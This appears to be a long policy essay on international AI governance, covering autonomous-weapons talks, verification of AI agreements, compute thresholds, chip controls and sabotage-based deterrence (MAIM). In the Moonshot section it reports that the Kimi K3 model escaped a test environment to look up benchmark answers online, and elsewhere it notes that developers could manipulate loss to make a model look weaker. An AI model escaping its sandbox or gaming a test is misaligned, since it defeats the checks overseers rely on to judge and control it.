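Far more states take part in talks on autonomous weapons than in talks on frontier models. The oldest of the weapons talks are in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. States began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014 and later set up a group of government experts. In 2019 the United States, China and Russia all accepted the group's 11 guiding principles, one of which is that people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon. The principles are not legally binding and do not ban any specific weapon.

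In 2023 the convention's members asked the group to formulate the "elements of an instrument". The draft it worked from proposed banning systems that nobody could use lawfully and setting conditions for all the others. The group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Its mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding, so even complete success would not have produced a treaty. States still had no treaty on autonomous weapons in early December.

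The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement, and several have been unwilling to agree. Russia holds that the existing law of war is enough. The United States has preferred voluntary standards. China says it supports a ban, but only on weapons that are lethal, work without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, attack indiscriminately and learn beyond what their makers expected. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could agree with Trump that people must always be involved in military decisions without giving up anything it plans to build.

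Supporters of a treaty have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but such resolutions aren't binding. The first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It mainly asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a stronger text that called for the Geneva group to finish its work with a view to negotiations. The United States, which had earlier voted in favour, voted against.

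| Forum | United States | China | Russia | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, Geneva, 2019 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Statement |
| General Assembly on autonomous weapons, 2023 | For | Abstained | Against | Statement |
| General Assembly on military AI in general, 2024 | For | For | Against | Statement |
| Disarmament committee on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against | Statement |
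| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Launched it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Statement |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Statement |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Statement |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Statement |

### REAIM and the American declaration

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. It covers all military uses of AI, including software that analyses intelligence or plans supplies. The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. China joined the first summit's "call to action", a general appeal for responsible use, but did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul the following year. At the third summit, in A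 Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

The declaration on military AI that the United States launched at the first REAIM summit is more practical. States that endorse it say they will have senior officials oversee important uses, train the people who operate the systems, test the systems throughout their service life and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It has no inspections or penalties, and each state judges its own conduct. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but Washington dropped that passage from the November 2023 revision. Biden and Xi agreed on much the same idea in Lima a year later.

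The three largest military powers could all accept general principles in 2019, but none endorsed the more specific A Coruña document in 2026. A change of government in the United States partly explains its position. China's absences fit its longer habit of backing broad principles but avoiding texts that might restrict its forces or that its rivals wrote.

States that want a ban could leave the consensus forum and write a treaty among themselves, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty sharply reduced the trade in mines and stigmatized their use in much of the world, even though the United States, China and Russia never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might restrain arms exporters and smaller armies. It would not bind the three states with the most money to spend on such weapons, and a country that signed might regret it if it went to war with one of them.

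## What could rivals share or check without helping each other compete?

The United States and China have agreed to exchange views on AI risks, but neither wants to teach the other how to build a better model. They can probably share definitions, record-keeping methods and tools for checking compliance with an agreement at fairly low risk, but they have good reason to keep their best hacking tests private.

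### Tests for safe cooperation

Rivals have shared sensitive technology when both stood to gain. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

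Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use that example and ask four questions about any joint work on AI safety:

- Would it make the world's most advanced models more capable?
- Would it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
- Would it expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid?
- Would it give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

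They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification tools and agreed procedures than on evaluations or shared computing facilities. But the answers also vary within each of these subjects. The table, which combines the first two questions, shows this for four things that rivals might exchange.

| What rivals might share | Could it make a model more capable? | Could it reveal secrets? | Could it open a way to do harm? |
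|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Yes, if they include ways to draw out a model's best performance | Yes, for hacking and weapons | Yes, if the rival gets access to the model |
| Incident reports | Slightly, if they describe how an agent succeeded | Yes, about the victim's defences | Yes, until the victim repairs the flaw |
| Safety research | Often | Sometimes, about training methods | Rarely, if the work is public |
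| Verification tools | Rarely | Yes, about chips and data centres | Yes, if one side can make the tool report falsely |

Sharing evaluation methods with rivals is risky partly because testers try to find out the most a model can do, and the techniques they use can also improve products. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A numerical test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for. Rivals could still compare how they record test settings and calculate errors, or work together on tests for false and biased answers.

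Two rival governments could agree on a definition of an AI incident and reveal almost nothing, since it would contain only what both already know. A report on a particular incident is more sensitive. The governments could exchange the date, the type of system affected and the severity, but withhold the technique until the victim has repaired the flaw.

Safety research is the hardest to sort because some of it also helps rivals compete. Training models on human feedback made them safer, but also more useful and easier to sell. A method that stops a model from copying itself without permission protects everyone, whoever uses it, but one that makes an agent follow orders more reliably would also improve a military agent. American and Chinese researchers already write safety papers together, and China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American researchers since 2017.

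Verification tools do best on these tests because they mostly confirm what a state has already said. The Open Skies Treaty, which the United States and Russia have since left, let members fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others could see. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them. Two of the researchers work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, so they may favour cooperation more than a security official would.

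### Ways to check an agreement

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs: confirming that the computing a state declares follows the rules, and confirming that the state has no undeclared computing that breaks them. Several methods can help with each.

| Method | What it can reveal | Ready today? | How a state could evade it |
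|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Where a state says its data centres and chips are | Yes | Leave a site off the list |
| Chip records | Chips that no declared site accounts for | Partly, since manufacturers and sellers keep records | Smuggle chips or make them secretly |
| Inspections | What hardware a site contains | Yes, if the host agrees | Stop the forbidden work before a visit |
| Devices attached to chips | Traffic between chips, or the power they use | No | Tamper with the device or disguise the work |
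| Security features inside chips | Which program a chip ran | Partly, since some leading chips have the basic features | Exploit a flaw in the chip |
| Intelligence | Construction, power use, purchases and private messages | Yes | Spread the chips over many ordinary buildings |
| Whistle-blowers and interviews | What employees know | Yes, in simple forms | Use a few loyal people and punish anyone who talks |

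Counting chips resembles the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's tools with what AI would need. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its container. AI inspectors can count chips too, but the same chip may help design a medicine and train a forbidden model on the same day.

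With the methods that work today, a verifier can therefore learn a good deal about buildings but little about what happens inside the computers. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are still fairly hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, because physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. A state that admits inspectors to its data centres can use simpler monitoring devices, but it also takes a greater risk of espionage.

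*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement. States could already verify that partners were using pooled resources as promised. They could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Harack and colleagues expected only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons even then. An army is unlikely to show a rival the software in its drones, and it could change the software after the inspectors left. The understanding on human involvement in military decisions that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November would be among the hardest to check.

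### What inspections can catch

Suppose a state declares 50 data centres and breaks the agreement at two of them, and inspectors visit ten of the 50 at random. The chance that they miss the first offending site is 40/50, and the chance that they then miss the second is 39/49. Multiplying the two gives about a 64% chance of missing both, so they have about a 36% chance of visiting at least one.

If the inspectors draw a new random ten sites in each of four rounds, and the violations continue at the same two sites, their chance of catching at least one rises to about 84%. They could raise it to 96% by never visiting a site twice, but the state could then move the forbidden work to sites it knew would not be visited again.

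These figures assume that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they visit the right site. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of detecting a violation falls to 19% for one round and 57% for four. These lower figures may be more realistic until inspectors can reliably tell what the chips have been used for.

If both violations take place at undeclared sites, inspecting the declared ones will never catch them, however many rounds there are. A state that means to cheat would probably choose undeclared sites.

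Finding a hidden site takes other methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists remote sensing of a building's appearance and heat, and monitoring electricity use for patterns that suggest a large group of chips. Suppose that in a given year intelligence has a 30% chance of exposing a hidden site, chip records 25% and whistle-blowers 20%. If these methods work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%. Baker and colleagues recommend combining methods for this reason. But the methods may fail together, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence can also pressure the companies that keep the chip records.

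### Checking a model without seeing it

An inspector who could read a model's weights could also steal them. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that would let a state prove what it did without handing over the model:

1. While a data centre trains a model, its hardware calculates a short string of characters from the code, data and weights. The string, called a cryptographic commitment, reveals nothing useful about them, but changing a single number in the weights would change the string.
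2. The state gives its rival the string and keeps the model.
3. Later, the state loads the encrypted model into a neutral data centre that both states built and guard together. The centre recalculates the string to confirm that this is the same model.
4. The centre runs the rival's secret tests on the model and releases only the results.

The rival would learn, for example, that the model failed a test of weapons knowledge, without seeing the model. The state that built the model would not see the test questions.

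The first step needs trustworthy hardware. Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features, which let a chip process data that the machine's owner can't read. States could instead put new monitoring devices in the network that connects the chips. Harack and colleagues think states could design and install these devices in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take years to spread, and nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

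Several months seems optimistic for equipment that a hostile intelligence service would attack. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade both kinds of hardware until engineers make substantial progress, and they recommend running pilot projects and trying to defeat the devices. No two rival governments are known to have built a neutral data centre for this purpose.

### Limits based on computing power

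Many proposed agreements would limit or regulate a model according to the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of models trained with more than a set number of operations. A network of government institutes could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. Such a threshold is attractive because chips are physical objects with a known maximum output.

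Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some used considerably fewer operations than that (the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). A treaty that copied the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53 would have missed most of the year's Claude models.

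Lowering the threshold makes cheating easier to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment.

| Training run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | About 32,000 | About 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | About 3,200 | About 4.5 megawatts |

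A satellite analyst has a fair chance of noticing a new 45-megawatt site, but a 4.5-megawatt site looks like any other modest data centre. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is already near the bottom of that range. The threshold would also need to keep falling. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take fewer than 10²⁵ a little over two years later.

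Users of the forum LessWrong quickly disagreed about how much Kaplan's statement matters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for most agreements that rely on checking computing power, and noted that the figure covers post-training as well as pre-training. Another user replied that "most" models may not include the strongest ones. If the most dangerous abilities still need more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold covers the models that matter most. The objection is fair, but a treaty using that threshold would work only until efficiency gains let developers reach those abilities with less computing power.

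Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, instead said that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation, and that rules should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. IT之家 reports that since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, even though it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

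Another option is to limit a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text before post-training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. Unlike a computing threshold, loss reflects better methods as well as more chips. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's published figures show its loss measure falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

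Loss also has faults as a measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could also manipulate loss to make a model look weaker than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a very capable model could avoid the letter "Z" entirely, and would then predict ordinary text badly. Comparing loss between companies is also difficult. OpenAI, for example, measured it on its own private code, which it would be very unlikely to give to a Chinese developer.

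*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes instead to limit the share of a company's computing that goes to making models more capable. The company would log every job its chips ran, and auditors would check the log. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company with 200,000 H100s could hide the work of 12,000, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in less than a month.

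A computing threshold is still an easy way to decide which projects inspectors should examine first, but an agreement would also need tests of what the models can do and a date for revising the threshold.

### What companies hold and what they may say

Governments can negotiate an agreement, but companies have most of the data needed to check it, such as the number of operations a training run took. Even a friendly evaluator can have trouble publishing such evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the research group access to internal information and then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The stated purpose of the redactions was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions had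 affected them, but a Chinese inspector would presumably get less information.

Companies sometimes decide to disclose information even though it may help their competitors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company. A treaty could build on such arrangements, because a Chinese official might trust an evaluator that both governments had approved.

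Company staff can explore these ideas in unofficial meetings, which diplomats call Track II dialogues. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice in 2023. The Safe AI Forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together mainly academics, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At their 2024 meeting in Venice, the participants singled out verification as a subject for joint research.

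An engineer at such a meeting can say that a proposed monitoring device would slow training by a tenth, and nobody has to treat this as a negotiating position. But the participants can't commit their governments, and a Chinese participant may not be free to disagree with Beijing in front of foreigners. The meetings seem most useful for working out technical details before officials need them.

The law limits what companies can exchange. American export rules cover some technical information as well as chips, and Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers may have to check their partners against sanctions lists. Investment rules add checks on joint ventures. Export rules generally exempt published information, so a company may be free to put a safety method on its website but need a licence to explain an unpublished detail to a Chinese engineer. Publishing is often legally simpler, but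 it suits only work that the company is willing to let anyone have.

Competition law can be an obstacle even among American companies. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court might treat a joint promise to delay new models as a cartel restricting supply. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones companies could use individually, which is probably safer legally than a promise to one another. Sharing test methods carries less risk because it doesn't fix prices or output. The government can also reduce the risk by approving a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. That defence would not protect them from Chinese or European competition law.

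### Moonshot's restraint without a treaty

A company can also act alone. The Chinese developer Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, Moonshot said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from both the training text and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. The company said it did not want to release open weights that extended what AI could do in hacking.

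Moonshot tested the effect by having models exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

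The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also kept its score below that of DeepSeek's model, which fits Moonshot's stated aim. But the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, and Moonshot can't recall it. Removing the material from training should give longer-lasting protection than teaching a model to refuse, because a user who wants the missing skill has to supply the training material, though a well-equipped attacker could do that.

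Moonshot acted without a treaty, but it was under pressure. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. In August the earlier model, K3, had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. About a week before the release, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws automatically. Publishing a model's weights in effect exports them to everyone, so Moonshot may have been preparing for a Chinese rule as well as reassuring foreigners.

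A rival can check part of Moonshot's account by downloading the model and testing it. No outsider can confirm the 90.5%, because Moonshot did not release the version trained without the cuts. Moonshot may still have that version. The cuts also do little to stop a criminal looking for a free hacking tool, since DeepSeek's model is better at hacking by Moonshot's own figures.

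## Should a state race, deter or bargain?

A state that fears a rival's AI can try to stay ahead, threaten to sabotage the rival's projects, or agree to mutual limits. The United States mostly races but also bargains some. In November 2026, it tightened its chip controls three days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

### Chip controls

The United States tries to slow China down mainly by controlling the sale of advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department first restricted sales of these chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022, and has revised the rules several times since. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a developer with a third of its rival's computing power would reach each new ability about a year later.

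American policy on selling chips to China has not been consistent. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a much stronger chip than China could legally buy before, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and pay for Nvidia's research. Opponents say that every chip sold helps train a rival's models.

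Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries and use it over the internet. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, which restricts sales of AI chips to overseas data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Sellers and data centres must check whether anyone in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, owns or controls the customer, even indirectly. Companies will also need licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Those with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence.

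The Commerce Department skipped the usual public comment period. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, which called the rule long-awaited and linked it to a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned. Johnson cites reports that Nvidia made $12 billion in chip deals with the Chinese company Megaspeed and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

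The rule makes American diplomacy harder. Singapore, for example, led two of the joint tests run by the international network of AI institutes, and its companies now need permission to buy the chips. The administration was divided over how to regulate overseas sales, and officials prepared for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the improvement in relations. But the Shenzhen meeting went ahead. The day before it, Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI, according to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026). Chip controls evidently don't rule out talks, though they may limit what China is willing to offer.

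### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

A state can also try to limit the spread of its rival's models. On November 20, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

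The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model may be harder to remove, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

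The comparison is weaker for a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, because it doesn't have to send any data to China and the developer can't switch the model off. The company depends on the developer mainly for the next version. The chairmen point out that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They also warn that a model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss.

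Their most worrying evidence concerns hacking. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. The chairmen conclude that the United States can no longer count on a safe six-month lead in hacking. They also cite public reports that an intruder who breached several South Korean banks used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

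The report's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring suppliers to list the AI components in their products. Such a list would be useful regardless of one's view of China, because companies need to know which models they have in order to fix them. But criminals don't follow procurement rules, so a ban on official use would not have protected the Korean banks.

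The chairmen also want the government to support an American open-weight alternative. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes the present choice as between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. A bill that Congress advanced in September has a similar aim, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This aim may conflict with keeping a lead, because Chinese developers could download an American open-weight model too. The two aims are compatible only if the open model stays some way behind the best closed ones, but then it may not attract customers who want the strongest free model.

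### Does a lead buy time for safety?

The best argument for racing is that somebody will build very powerful AI and that it matters who does so first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a supporter of chip controls, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help to make better AI. A leader that is well ahead also has time to stop and test. Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly argued that a government project might use part of its lead to work on safety.

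A lead gives a country time to fix safety problems only if the country is willing to use that time. Suppose the best American company is six months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American company. If it delays a release by two months to fix a safety problem, it loses first place at home, although the country is still ahead of China. The government could make all American companies wait, but it would have to accept a smaller lead over China. It would also have to know how large the lead is. If officials think the lead is six months when it is three, a four-month pause would put China ahead.

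Racing can also shorten a state's lead. A rival that is behind has more reason to skip tests, steal weights or copy models through distillation. It may also decide that it must stop the leader from finishing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

"Mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, is a strategy in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang in the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They use "superintelligence" as AI developers do, to mean AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

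Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument that rivals would have a strong reason to stop a state from building superintelligence. A state that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat even a nuclear arsenal, and a state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next.

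A state that followed this strategy would spy on its rival's AI projects and say what it would not tolerate. If it saw a recursion beginning, it might first secretly corrupt training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them or their power supply. The argument is that a rival that expected this response would not begin. To reduce the danger of war, the strategy also calls for inspections, data centres far from towns, and talks about what would trigger an attack.

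In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and it doesn't have to guess whether somebody has launched one. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to act before the harm occurs, so it needs to know what its rival is about to achieve.

### Can a state see the danger in time?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that a state can observe a rival's AI progress well enough to deter it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he imagines that American spies see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Washington then attacks a harmless project. Spies could also make the opposite mistake and miss a new method that needs few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 for roughly this reason.

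Spying also gives the watched state a reason for alarm, since an agent who can measure a project's progress can often steal its methods. Each government may also fear that the other will wrongly think it is close to success. A government that expects to be attacked because of such a mistake has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They expect recursive AI development to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. Their reply fairly answers the claim that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that states would have good enough information to use MAIM safely.

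### What would trigger an attack?

MAIM's main threshold is fully automated AI research. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that companies will reach this threshold gradually. AI may do 30% of a laboratory's research one year and 60% the next. No single increase would justify bombing a data centre, and by the time the figure reached 100% it might be too late. General progress in programming also helps with AI research, so a company could approach the threshold without aiming for it.

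Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with the clear line of a nuclear attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. But both governments would recognise a blackout across half a country, while an outsider would find it much harder to see that a company had automated its research.

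Inspections could make the threshold clearer, and under the proposal the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without the inspections. He suggests setting the threshold much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. That would be easier to monitor, but it would also hold back harmless uses of AI.

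### Would sabotage work, and would it stay limited?

Sabotage may only delay a project, because developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the damage. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. A state that expects to dominate the world may accept such a delay.

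Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are easier to stop than that. The data centres are so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground, company security is lax, and a state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They add that the threat would be useful even if a rival continued, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose safer methods.

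This makes good security a problem for the strategy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* accordingly lists avoiding level 5 security among the policies that would suit supporters of MAIM. But weak security also lets the rival steal the model and may let criminals in.

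The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. If leaders believed the threat regardless, they would watch each other with near paranoia, a situation he and his RAND colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states would be tempted to attack anyway, and that a known series of steps gives both sides chances to stop.

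Delaney gives rough odds for the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of the outcome that MAIM predicts. The same figures give about a 17% chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but a strategy that could lead to nuclear war if it fails needs better odds.

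MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what frightened states might do than as a policy for them to adopt. Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse, that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, none of which would let one country dominate immediately. If progress is sudden instead, a promise not to attack would be much less reassuring.

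### From mutual restraint to a treaty

Bargaining can begin without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. The exchange was quick, but neither side could verify the other's cuts, and doubts about Russia's persisted for years.

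A treaty takes longer and can include inspections, which make a large difference. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme after signing it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let inspectors visit missile sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. That treaty eventually failed too, when the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

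*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a council led by the United States and China that other states could join. Members would limit the computing power used to train a model and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or helps people evade the limits. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips, and countries that refused to cooperate could face sanctions and visa bans.

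The case for such a treaty is that a state can't protect itself from a rival's accident by being careful at home. If a badly controlled superintelligence would endanger everyone, both countries gain if neither builds one. Critics can reply that a mistaken treaty would delay medical and scientific advances for little benefit, and that a state that cheated could gain enormously.

The research ban is the hardest part to enforce, because a new training method can begin as a few lines on a whiteboard. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses assigning enforcement to a technical body with staff from some of the signatory countries. Its inspectors would have to learn enough about the research they inspect to recognise a forbidden project, without taking useful ideas back to their own countries. The ban would also restrict ordinary scientific work, so it needs a much stronger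 justification than a rule about reporting incidents.

### A game of racing and restraint

A simple game shows when restraint makes sense. Two states each choose whether to race or restrain. If both restrain, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. If one or both race, there is also a chance *p* of a disaster that takes *L* points from each state. The table gives one state's average result.

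| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 3 | 0 − *pL* |
| This state races | 4 − *pL* | 1 − *pL* |

Let *q* be the chance that the rival shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 3*q* − (1 − *q*)*pL* on average, and racing is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) − *pL*. The first expression minus the second is *qpL* − 1, so restraint is the better choice only if *q* is greater than 1/(*pL*).

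Suppose each state would lose 20 points in a disaster. A state gains one extra point by racing, whatever its rival does. Restraint prevents the risk of disaster only if the rival also shows restraint.

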